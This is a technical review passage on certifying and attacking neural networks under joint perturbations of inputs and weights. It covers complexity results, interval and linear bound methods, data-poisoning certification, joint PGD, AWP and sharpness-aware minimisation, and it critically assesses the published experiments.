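The trained values $u_1=1$, $u_2=-1$ and first-layer weights of 2, −1, −1 and 3 give back $3x_1-4x_2$. If these weights are unknown, every term is a product of three unknowns, even though the activation pattern is fixed. A verifier can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as extra unknowns, so that each equation multiplies only two unknowns together. This makes the constraints bilinear, which is simpler but still nonlinear.

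Linear programming relies on the fact that the point halfway between two solutions of a set of linear constraints is also a solution. This can fail when a constraint multiplies two variables. For example, $w_{11}=2$ with $x_1=1$ and $w_{11}=1$ with $x_1=2$ both give $w_{11}x_1=2$, but the point halfway between them gives $1.5\times1.5=2.25$.

### How hard the exact question is

Wurm studies how much harder these products make verification, in a preprint dated 25 September 2026. His results place WFAULT, the attacker's search for an unsafe pair of weights and input, and WSAFE, the certifier's counterpart, in complexity classes, which group problems by how hard their worst cases are:

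- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a ReLU network with fixed weights has an adversarial input is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP.
- **∃ℝ**, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.
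- **∀ℝ** contains the opposite questions, such as whether a system has no solution.

A solution to polynomial equations isn't always a short proof, because it can be irrational or have too many digits to write down. Starting from 2 and squaring 30 times takes only 30 short equations, but the result has more than a billion binary digits.

Wurm proves that WFAULT is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose units all apply the identity function. With fixed weights, such a network is a single linear map, and the standard verification questions about it can be answered in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, WFAULT is also ∃ℝ-complete, and WSAFE is ∀ℝ-complete. These results hold even if each weight is confined to an interval as narrow as $P^{-c}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is any constant chosen in advance. Building analog chips to tighter tolerances therefore doesn't remove the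 worst-case difficulty.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be ∃ℝ-complete. It has unknowns $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k$, each confined to a short interval between 1/2 and 2, and constraints of the forms $\xi_a+\xi_b=\xi_c$ and $\xi_a\xi_b=1$. Wurm builds a network that can reach an unsafe output exactly when these constraints have a solution:

1. The network has one input, fixed at 1. For each unknown $\xi_i$, an edge with an uncertain weight leads from the input to a node $v_i$. The node's value equals the weight, which can be anything in the interval for $\xi_i$.
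2. For each sum constraint, the definition of an unsafe output includes the condition $v_a+v_b=v_c$.
3. For each product constraint, the network uses another uncertain weight $q$ on two edges. One edge starts at $v_a$ and produces $q\,v_a$, and the other starts at the input and produces $q$. An unsafe output must have $q=v_b$ and $q\,v_a=1$, which together mean that $v_av_b=1$.

An attacker who finds weights that produce an unsafe output has therefore solved the original equations. For WSAFE, Wurm uses ReLU units to add up the absolute errors in all the equations. The total is zero only if every equation holds, so the network is safe if the total is always positive.

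Most exact verifiers for ReLU networks use mixed-integer linear programs or similar methods that treat the weights as constants. If the weights become variables, the constraints become bilinear, which mixed-integer linear programs don't allow. Wurm also concludes that, unless ∃ℝ equals NP, any reformulation as a mixed-integer linear program must grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size. He suggests methods from polynomial optimisation instead, such as splitting the weight intervals into smaller and smaller pieces.

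Wurm used a language model to propose problem formulations and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself. The reduction for WFAULT is short enough to check by hand.

### Limits of the hardness result

Wurm's proof fixes the input at 1, so all the difficulty comes from the weights. The result still applies to joint robustness, since a fixed input is a special case of an uncertain one. But it doesn't show that verification is harder when both the input and the weights can change than when only the weights can.

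A simple argument that isn't in Wurm's paper does show that the combination can be hard. Suppose a linear network computes $h=Wx$ with a fixed matrix $W$ and then outputs $a\cdot h$. The original input $x$ and the trained weights $a$ are all zero, and each coordinate of $x$ and $a$ can move by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_w$. If only $x$ or only $a$ changes, the output stays at zero. If both change, the largest possible output is

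$$\varepsilon_x\,\varepsilon_w\max_{s_i,\,t_j\in\{-1,1\}}\sum_{i,j}s_i\,W_{ij}\,t_j.$$

This is entirely a cross term. Computing the maximum for an arbitrary matrix is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For this network, the question is trivial when only the inputs or only the weights change, but NP-hard when both do. Smaller budgets only rescale the answer. This is a weaker hardness result than Wurm's theorem, since ∃ℝ is probably harder than NP, but here neither kind of change is hard to analyse alone.

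Wurm's proof also requires a weight shared by two edges. Convolutional layers share weights this way, but ordinary fully connected layers don't. Wurm leaves open whether WFAULT is still ∃ℝ-hard when every edge has its own weight and interval. The complexity is also open when only one parameter is uncertain.

The weights in the theorem can take any real value in their intervals. That suits analog hardware, but a digital weight has only finitely many possible values. An attacker can write down a digital fault and anyone can check it quickly, so WFAULT for digital weights is in NP. A mixed-integer linear program can even represent such weights exactly by treating each stored bit as a separate variable. If $b$ is a bit and $z$ is a value between 0 and $M$, the constraints

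$$0\le p\le Mb,\qquad z-M(1-b)\le p\le z$$

force $p$ to equal $bz$, and all of them are linear. The conclusion about mixed-integer programs therefore doesn't apply to bit flips, although Wurm gives them as one of his motivations. Size is still a serious obstacle: ResNet-18 has 93.5 million stored bits, and the program needs a separate product for each bit every time the network uses the weight.

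The theorem also depends on exact answers. In the proof, an unsafe output has to satisfy the equations exactly, and a tiny error in one weight can make it safe. Verification is easier if the verifier may give either answer when the network is extremely close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, because an attack that succeeds by some margin still works after its weights are rounded to a moderate number of digits.

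*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification against input perturbations can be hard even without artificially precise weights. Soltanalian adds small independent noise to every weight and bias, and proves that no verifier can give exact answers about the resulting network in polynomial time on average unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. His construction works with noise that has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005.

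All these results concern complete verifiers, which must decide every case correctly. An incomplete verifier may leave some cases undecided, but any certificate it issues is valid. It can be fast, and for some networks it decides almost every case.

### Intervals for inputs and weights

Interval propagation, the simplest incomplete method, keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. It calculates these limits layer by layer, in roughly the time it takes to run the network twice. To handle uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs, it needs one more rule, for multiplying two intervals. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the lowest and highest products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so checking the four combinations of endpoints is enough.

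For the small network, let each input coordinate and each of the eight weights move by up to 0.1. The input coordinates are then in $[0.9,\,1.1]$ and $[0.4,\,0.6]$, and the first weight is in $[1.9,\,2.1]$.

| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1.9 × 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.05 | 2.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.95 |
| $h_2$ | ReLU(−1.1 × 1.1 + 2.9 × 0.4) = 0 | −0.9 × 0.9 + 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.05 |
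| Score for A | 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.84 | 1.1 × 1.95 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 2.25 |
| Score for B | −0.1 × 1.95 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.195 | 0.1 × 1.95 + 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.35 |

Subtracting B's highest score from A's lowest gives a lower bound of −0.51 on the margin, but the true worst case is −0.42. The bound is too low because it uses $h_1=1.05$ for A's score and $h_1=1.95$ for B's, and $h_1$ can't have both values at once.

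Wicker and colleagues note that merging the last layer with the property under test gives a better bound. Here that means working with $u_1$ and $u_2$, which lie in $[0.8,\,1.2]$ and $[-1.2,\,-0.8]$ respectively. The lowest margin is then $0.8\times1.05-1.2\times1.05=-0.42$, which is exact, whereas the all-layer formula from Tsai and colleagues gives −0.77.

If every budget is $r$, the merged calculation gives a worst-case margin of

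$$1-14r-2r^2,$$

so it certifies the network up to $r\approx0.071$. With only the inputs or only the weights uncertain, the worst-case margin is $1-7r$ and the limit is 1/7, or about 0.143. The joint limit is slightly less than half of that because of the cross term $-2r^2$.

Intervals are much less accurate when values that depend on the same unknown should cancel. Suppose a layer turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$. Applying this layer twice produces $(2x_1,\,2x_2)$, so changing each input by at most $\varepsilon_x$ moves each output by at most $2\varepsilon_x$. Interval propagation doubles the range at each layer, giving a limit of $4\varepsilon_x$. After ten layers, the true limit is $32\varepsilon_x$ and the interval limit is $1{,}024\,\varepsilon_x$. The weights in this example are fixed, and uncertain weights would make the intervals even wider.

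### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps more of these connections. Instead of two numbers, it gives each value a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the unknowns, so later layers can still cancel matching terms. To handle uncertain weights, it also needs linear bounds on products. Wicker and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities. If a weight $w$ is at least $w_L$ and the value $z$ it multiplies is at least $z_L$, one of them is

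$$wz\;\ge\;w_L\,z+w\,z_L-w_L\,z_L.$$

The difference between the two sides is $(w-w_L)(z-z_L)$, which is at most the product of the two intervals' widths. For a weight in $[1.9,\,2.1]$ and an input in $[0.9,\,1.1]$, the bound is at most 0.04 too low. Halving both budgets cuts this maximum error to a quarter, so the method works best for small joint perturbations. The errors still add up over the many products in a large layer.

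*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that automates such bounds. The library represents a network as a graph of operations whose starting points include both the inputs and the weights. A user can let any of these vary, and the library computes linear bounds on the output. The rule for bounding products of two unknowns came from earlier work on transformers. Attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so verifying a transformer involves such products even when the weights are fixed.

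One of their examples is a three-layer network with fixed weights and two inputs that can each move by up to 2. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 32 on the output, and linear bounds lower this to about 24. The true maximum is about 18.9.

The library can in principle handle inputs and weights that vary together, but the paper's weight experiment keeps the images fixed. Xu and colleagues trained networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 units, about 55,000 weights, on small samples of MNIST and of a similar dataset of clothing images. They wanted a "flat" loss, one that can't rise much when the weights change slightly. They then let each layer's weights change by up to 1% of that layer's Euclidean norm. For ordinary MNIST training, their upper bounds on the rise in the training loss were between 2.79 and 4.77. Training on the bounds reduced them to between 0.95 and 1.83.

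That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't certify correct predictions. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. The loss alone guarantees a correct prediction only when it is below 0.69, and a rise of 0.95 exceeds that limit even if the loss starts near zero.

The same library handled much larger networks when only the inputs could change. One network had a verified error of 66.62% on CIFAR-10 at an input budget of 8/255. Another had a verified error of 91.27% on downscaled ImageNet images from 1,000 classes at a budget of 1/255.

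### Weight boxes in Bayesian networks

Wicker and colleagues tested joint certificates on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one trained value for each. They asked how likely weights drawn from this distribution are to be safe for every input in a given region. This corresponds to an attacker who sees the drawn weights before choosing the input.

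The algorithm draws a set of weights, places a box around it and uses intervals or linear bounds to check every combination of weights in the box and inputs in the region. If the check succeeds, the box has a joint certificate. The algorithm repeats this many times, merges overlapping boxes and adds up the probability inside the safe ones. The total is a lower bound on the probability of drawing safe weights.

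The first large test used a network that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. The network had four inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and nine possible outputs. The certified probabilities for four safety properties were between 0.970 and 0.9999. Interval propagation took 26 to 136 seconds per property. Linear bounds took about five times as long and gave slightly higher probabilities for two of the four.

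The MNIST experiments used input budgets of 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. With two hidden layers of 256 units, more than half of 100 test images had a certified probability above 0.9. With two hidden layers of 512 units (about 670,000 weights), the average certified probability was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws. These joint certificates cover fairly large networks, but the input budget for the two-layer networks is tiny, since 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image.

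The weight budget is harder to judge because the algorithm scales each side of a box to the variance of the corresponding weight. In a network with a million independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends four standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight contains only about $3\times10^{-28}$ of the probability. A box that extends 5.5 standard deviations contains about 96%. A high certified probability for a large network therefore requires boxes that are very wide relative to the spread of the weights, and bounds of this kind can certify such boxes only if the spread is small. The results show that the method works for those trained distributions, but not that a network of this size would tolerate a weight error of, say, 1%.

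### From changed training data to changed weights

An attacker who can alter the training data changes the weights indirectly. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, certify predictions against such an attacker who can also perturb the test input. Their method calculates the weight intervals instead of taking them as given:

1. It replaces every training example with a box that contains all the allowed changes to that example.
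2. It runs training on these boxes, so the losses, gradients and updated weights all become intervals.
3. It places a box around the test input and passes it through the network with interval weights. If every possible output gives the correct class, the prediction has a certificate.

The last step is a joint certificate, as defined in the definitions section. The weight intervals contain every set of weights that the altered data could produce, along with many that it couldn't. The certificate covers all of them, so it would also cover a memory fault that kept the weights inside their intervals.

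For multiplying intervals, Lorenz and colleagues use a formula based on midpoints $m$ and radii $r$. The product of intervals $A$ and $B$ has midpoint $m_Am_B$ and radius

$$|m_A|\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|+r_A\,r_B.$$

The last term is the cross term. For $2\pm0.1$ times $1\pm0.1$, the radius is $0.2+0.1+0.01=0.31$, which gives the interval $[1.69,\,2.31]$. The exact interval is $[1.71,\,2.31]$, so the formula is slightly loose. However, applying it to whole matrices takes only ordinary matrix multiplications.

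Training is much harder to certify than a single prediction because it repeats these calculations many times. At each step, the algorithm subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the weights. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so the weight intervals can never shrink. Suppose the gradient equals the weight and the step size is 0.1. Each training step then reduces the distance between two starting weights by 10%. Interval arithmetic does not account for the connection between the weight and its gradient, so it widens the interval by 10% instead. After 100 steps, an initial radius of 0.1 should have shrunk to about 0.000003, but the calculated radius is about 1,400.

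Lorenz and colleagues recommend few training steps and small step sizes for this reason. They tested the method on two binary classification tasks, where guessing would be right about half the time. Training from scratch reached a certified accuracy of 75% on points in a two-dimensional plane, with budgets of 0.001 for both training and test data, and 60% on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with budgets of 0.0001. Starting from a network already trained on 100 clean examples gave better results, but the benefit of certified training disappeared as the starting network approached its best accuracy.

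If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0001 is about one-fortieth of a brightness step in an 8-bit image. No other 8-bit image is that close to the original, so the digit experiment shows that the method works but doesn't yet protect against any change an attacker could make to an ordinary image file. Lorenz and colleagues say the main limitation is that the intervals are loose. Their software also doesn't fully account for rounding errors, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

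An earlier method by Wang and colleagues gives a probabilistic guarantee against changes to both training and test data. On 100 black-and-white digits, it could tolerate changes to a total of two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

Later work has concentrated on tighter bounds for the training stage. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes two incomplete methods, Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-CERT, which bound the weights after each training step. Its own method keeps errors from building up by putting the data changes, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. Because the weights are unknown, the problem contains products of unknowns, so it is a mixed-integer quadratic program instead of a linear one.

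Their certificates are exact, but so far they have demonstrated them only for small, linear models. Each certificate also assumes one particular set of starting weights and one order of the training data. Their example of an attacker's objective is test error on unperturbed inputs, which measures only the damage from altered training data. Certifying that objective against perturbed test inputs as well would add another set of unknowns, which would be multiplied by the uncertain weights.

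## Experiments: bounded perturbations of inputs and weights in attack and training

Certificates for joint perturbations currently work only for small networks, tiny perturbations or both. Attacks work on much larger networks but give only an upper bound on joint robustness. Tsai and colleagues measured this upper bound on MNIST with a version of PGD that changes inputs and weights together. Most other experiments with both kinds of perturbation use them only in training and then test the network with unperturbed weights.

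### Joint PGD

Joint PGD applies the PGD update to the input and the weights in the same step:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon_x}\left\{x^{(t)}+\alpha_x\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_{\theta^{(t)}}(x^{(t)}),y\big)\right\}$$

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon_w}\left\{\theta^{(t)}+\alpha_w\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta^{(t)}}(x^{(t)}),y\big)\right\}$$

Clip projects the inputs and weights back into their budgets. Tsai and colleagues start from the original input and the trained weights and take 100 steps, with step sizes of 0.01 for inputs and 0.0005 for weights. Over those steps, a pixel can change by up to 1 but a weight by only 0.05, so the attack can't fully use a weight budget above 0.05.

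On the small network from the background section, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05 for both inputs and weights, the first step lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.295. The second step lowers it to −0.42, the true joint worst case.

The search fails on the 10-dimensional classifier from the definitions section. In nine of its coordinates, both the input and the weight are zero. Each input's gradient is proportional to its weight, and each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so all 18 gradients are zero and the search never changes those coordinates. With budgets of 0.3, it stops at a margin of 0.49. The true worst case is −0.32, which requires changing both the input and the weight in each of the nine coordinates.

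Starting from a random point inside both budgets usually solves this problem, because the gradients there aren't zero. Trained networks rarely have exact zeros on both sides of a product, so the failure is probably milder in practice. Even so, random starts matter more for a joint attack than for an attack on inputs alone, and the published joint attack doesn't use them.

### The MNIST experiment

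Tsai and colleagues trained six copies of the 128-64-32-10 MNIST classifier from the section on margin bounds, using different losses. The network has no biases and about 111,000 weights. They attacked each copy over a grid of input and weight budgets and compared the areas under the resulting accuracy contours.

The losses combine PGD on the training inputs, a penalty on $\tau$ (the input part of the group's margin bound) and a penalty on $\zeta$ (the weight part). Tsai and colleagues give the areas in the workshop version.

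| Network | PGD on training inputs | Penalty coefficients | Input budget in training | Area |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | No | None | None | 12.18 |
| "Weight perturb" | No | 0.25 on $\tau$ and on $\zeta$ | 0.01 | 15.07 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | None | 0.09 | 20.37 |
| Adversarial training with a light weight penalty | Yes | 0.0003 on $\zeta$ | 0.08 | 21.51 |
| Adversarial training with a heavier weight penalty | Yes | 0.005 on $\zeta$ | 0.03 | 25.23 |
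| "Joint input-weight perturb" | No | 0.02 on $\tau$ and on $\zeta$ | 0.3 | 17.74 |

The most important finding is that the adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the standard one, apparently as a trade-off for its robustness to input changes. This may be because the weights grew. Xiao and colleagues, in their work on generalisation bounds, found that adversarial training increased the product of the layers' norms. The "weight perturb" network was only slightly more robust to input changes than the standard one.

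Adversarial training with the heavier weight penalty had the largest area, about 24% more than adversarial training alone. Tsai and colleagues conclude that their regulariser works and that min-max training is crucial for joint robustness. They also write that all three networks in their "non-singular" group, the last three in the table, clearly outperform the others. But the "joint input-weight perturb" network, which is in that group, had a smaller area than plain adversarial training.

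### How far the result can be trusted

The 24% comparison changes two things at once. Plain adversarial training used an input budget of 0.09, while the best network combined the penalty with a budget of 0.03. If adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to weight changes, training with a smaller budget might recover some of the lost area without any penalty. The experiment doesn't include the network that would test this, one trained with PGD at 0.03 and no penalty. The closest it comes to isolating the penalty is a network trained with the penalty and a budget of 0.08. Its area was 5.6% larger than with plain adversarial training, but its penalty coefficient was only about a seventeenth of the best network's.

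The "weight perturb" network wasn't trained against weight changes alone, since its loss also penalises $\tau$ with an input budget of 0.01. Its weak result on inputs therefore shows that the penalties did little at these settings, but doesn't show what training purely against weight changes would do. The three networks without PGD also used the Adam optimiser for 300 epochs, while the three with PGD followed a different recipe. This difference could affect the size of the weights and therefore their sensitivity to a fixed absolute change.

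Because the area depends on where the grid ends, a different grid can reverse the ranking. Suppose network P classifies everything correctly up to an input budget of 0.1 and a weight budget of 0.01, and fails beyond either limit. Network Q's limits are 0.04 and 0.03. On a grid that ends at 0.1 for inputs and 0.03 for weights, Q has the larger area, 0.0012 against 0.0010. If the weight axis ends at 0.02 instead, Q's area drops to 0.0008 and P has the larger area. Two networks trained with input budgets of 0.09 and 0.03 could well differ in this way.

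It's also unclear how many inputs share a weight change. The published formulas update one $X$ and one $W$, but $X$ could be a single image, a batch or the whole test set. The same accuracy would be more impressive if each image had its own weight change, because that attack is stronger.

The accuracies come from one attack with fixed step sizes and a single starting point. A stronger attack would lower them, possibly by different amounts for different networks. I would treat the finding about adversarial training as a credible observation about one small network, and the 24% as the result of one tuned comparison. Neither is a reliable estimate for larger networks.

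A sound replication would report:

- the accuracy at every pair of budgets, including the two axes where one budget is zero;
- results for a separate weight change per image and for one change shared by the whole test set;
- weight budgets relative to each layer's norm as well as in absolute terms;
- attacks with random restarts and several step sizes, and AutoAttack on the inputs after the weights have changed;
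- each training method at the same input budgets, with and without the penalty, over several training runs;
- average margins as well as accuracy;
- certificates for a sample of images, where the network is small enough.

Margins are useful because accuracy alone can make the two perturbations appear to interact when they don't. Accuracy can be 100% under either perturbation alone and 0% under both because the two reductions in margin add, with no cross term.

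### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes AWP, a method that also changes inputs and weights together, but only to train a network that resists input attacks. AWP addresses overfitting in adversarial training. After 200 epochs of adversarial training, a ResNet-18 variant withstood PGD on 84% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of test images. In networks with a large gap between training and test robustness, small weight changes also raised the loss on adversarial inputs more steeply.

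If $\rho(\theta)$ is the average loss on adversarial inputs, a natural way to discourage sharpness is to add the rise in loss under a weight change $v$. The original loss then cancels:

$$\rho(\theta)+\big[\rho(\theta+v)-\rho(\theta)\big]=\rho(\theta+v).$$

Choosing the worst $v$ for each batch gives the min-max-max problem from the definitions section. Each training step approximates it as follows:

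1. With the current weights, PGD takes ten steps to find an adversarial version of every image in the batch.
2. One gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on those images. The change in each layer can be at most $\gamma$ times the layer's norm.
3. The optimiser computes the gradient at the displaced weights and applies it to the original ones: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

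This takes about 8% more training time than ordinary adversarial training. In the main experiments $\gamma$ is 0.005, so if the change is spread evenly, each weight moves by about 0.5% of the layer's typical weight size. The inputs aren't recomputed for the new weights, so the pair isn't a true joint worst case. Repeating the first two steps fixes that in principle, but it improved robustness very little and took much longer. A rough search is evidently good enough for training, but a joint test of the finished network would need a more careful one.

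The main CIFAR-10 results test large networks using AutoAttack with an input budget of 8/255 and unperturbed weights. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs on original and adversarial images, MART puts extra emphasis on misclassified examples, and RST adds unlabelled images, with labels supplied by another network.

| Training method | Clean accuracy without AWP | With AWP | Robust accuracy without AWP | With AWP |
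|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP raises robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points and usually has little effect on clean accuracy. The robust figures come from the training checkpoint that did best against the attack on test images, so they are somewhat inflated both with and without AWP. Much of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting. For the ResNet-18 variant under PGD, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. At the best checkpoint of each run, it raised robust accuracy only from 52.79% to 55.39%.

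The direction of the weight change matters a great deal. Random changes flattened the loss only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights. Random changes as large as the weights flattened it only as much as adversarial changes 0.5% as large as the weights. They also made the network hard to train, so robustness fell. AWP's changes can also be too large. At $\gamma=0.02$, AWP gave the flattest loss of all the settings, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

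### A second joint measurement

The authors of AWP plotted flatness along random weight directions, which left open whether AWP-trained networks also resist adversarial weight changes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested this with a joint attack on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on inputs and weights together, with one weight change per batch, and kept the worst of ten restarts. From the resulting loss, they subtracted the loss under an input attack alone:

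$$\max_{v}\max_{x'}L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x'),y\big)-\max_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

This experiment measures the extra damage from changing the weights when the inputs are already under attack. Input changes were limited to 8/255, and changes to each layer's weights were limited to 0.075% of the layer's norm. Another measure averages the extra loss over random weight changes of up to 50%. The table shows 5 of the 19 training methods, most of them additions to ordinary adversarial training.

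| Training method | Robust error with the trained weights | Extra loss, random weight changes up to 50% | Extra loss, joint attack with weight changes up to 0.075% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image augmentation) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |

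With ordinary adversarial training, an adversarially chosen weight change did more than five times as much damage as random changes with a limit over 600 times larger. In the MNIST network, an absolute weight budget of 0.01 is about 20% of a typical first-layer weight and 4% of a typical last-layer weight at the usual random initialization. Even a very small joint attack can therefore seriously increase the loss of a larger network.

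AWP reduced the damage from 6.48 to 2.68. Seven of the other methods reduced it more, even though most of them don't perturb weights adversarially during training. AutoAugment, for example, reduced it to 0.69. This suggests that preventing overfitting matters at least as much as training directly against weight changes. All these networks were trained without early stopping, so plain adversarial training had overfitted badly. Stopping early would have reduced its robust error to 54.6%, close to AWP's 53.6%.

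The measurement is also relevant to AWP's theoretical justification, which bounds the gap between training and test robustness by the average rise in loss under random weight noise, then replaces that average with the worst case. Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the loss under input attack correlated more strongly with the average-case measure (0.85) than with the worst-case one (0.54). They warn that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen weight budget, which makes it harder to compare between methods.

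This experiment improves on the MNIST experiment as a joint test by using a larger network, restarts, a relative weight budget and an explicit rule for sharing weight changes. However, it reports losses instead of accuracy under the joint attack, and it covers only one pair of budgets. The main comparison also leaves out the same weight attack on clean images, which would show how much of the extra loss comes from combining the two perturbations. The experiment has no standard network for comparison, so it can't confirm that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to weight changes.

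A limited search of preprints from 2022 onwards found no replication of the MNIST experiment. A later theorem, in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022), gives sufficient conditions for a prediction on a training example to stay the same when the input and parameters change simultaneously. Roughly, the allowed parameter change is the margin left after the largest reduction the input change can cause, divided by twice the network's sensitivity to parameter changes. It therefore shrinks as the input budget grows. The theorem does not measure how trained networks behave under attack.

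### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights during training but leaves the inputs unchanged. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes SAM as taking a gradient step that raises the loss, then a descent step from the perturbed point. AWP does the same with adversarial inputs, so it in effect combines SAM with adversarial training. SAM was originally meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

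Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that sharpness-aware minimization also helps against input attacks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) explain this in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* using a single linear layer. A change $\delta$ to the input adds $W\delta$ to the layer's output, and a change $V$ to the weights adds $Vx$. Both shift the values that later layers receive, so training those layers to tolerate one shift may help with the other. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) makes a similar connection between changes to training images and changes to parameters.

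With both changes, the output is

$$(W+V)(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta+Vx+V\delta.$$

Adversarial training exposes a network to $W\delta$ and SAM exposes it to $Vx$, but only a method that perturbs both inputs and weights exposes it to the cross term $V\delta$.

The analogy also fails when several inputs share one weight change. In the small network, moving the input from $(1,\,0.5)$ to $(0.9,\,0.6)$ lowers $h_1$ by 0.3 and raises $h_2$ by 0.4. A weight change of about 12% of the first layer's norm has the same effect on those two values. But on the input $(0.5,\,1)$, that weight change raises $h_2$ and increases the margin of the correct class, B. An input attacker can choose a different harmful change for each image, while SAM in practice finds one weight change for a whole batch, so it can't reproduce the effects of all those input changes at once.

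Zhang and colleagues also study a simplified classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones, of average strength $\eta$, that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training with input budget $\varepsilon_x$ multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon_x)$. SAM with a small weight budget $\varepsilon_w$ multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\varepsilon_w^2$. If $\eta=0.1$ and both budgets are 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. To match adversarial training, SAM would need a weight budget of about 1.2, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

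Their experiments on real networks show a larger benefit. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 variant. The robust figures use AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ input budget of 32/255 (about 0.125) and no weight perturbation.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, strongest setting in the main comparison | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% |
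| The same with AWP | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| The same with AWP | 89.7% | 86.3% |

SAM is clearly more robust than standard training and doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But the $\ell_2$ test budget is only a quarter of the usual one on RobustBench, and the group's $\ell_\infty$ tests use 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255, so these results don't show that SAM would retain useful robustness at the standard budgets. The paper also gives the AutoAttack accuracy for one SAM setting as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, so small differences between settings aren't reliable.

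Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most, but their own CIFAR-100 results weaken that case. SAM reached at most 30.1% robust accuracy, with 77.8% clean accuracy. Adversarial training with a small $\ell_2$ budget of 16/255 nearly doubled robust accuracy to 57.9%, while clean accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 74.3%. SAM does require less computation, since adversarial training with ten PGD steps took about ten times as much as standard training.

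None of these tests perturbs the weights of the finished network, so they don't directly measure joint robustness. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* instead trains models to withstand large internal perturbations, treating the perturbations as part of the threat rather than as a training aid.

### Can flatness certify robustness?

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude that flatness in the weights implies robustness to input changes only locally, which limits how far one measurement could cover both problems. They found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, so flatness can be misleading further from the original input.

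Walter and colleagues derived their local guarantee from the curvature of the loss, reasoning that the slope is zero at a minimum. This leaves a gap because, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, training only brings the average slope to zero. Individual examples can still have large slopes that cancel out in the average.

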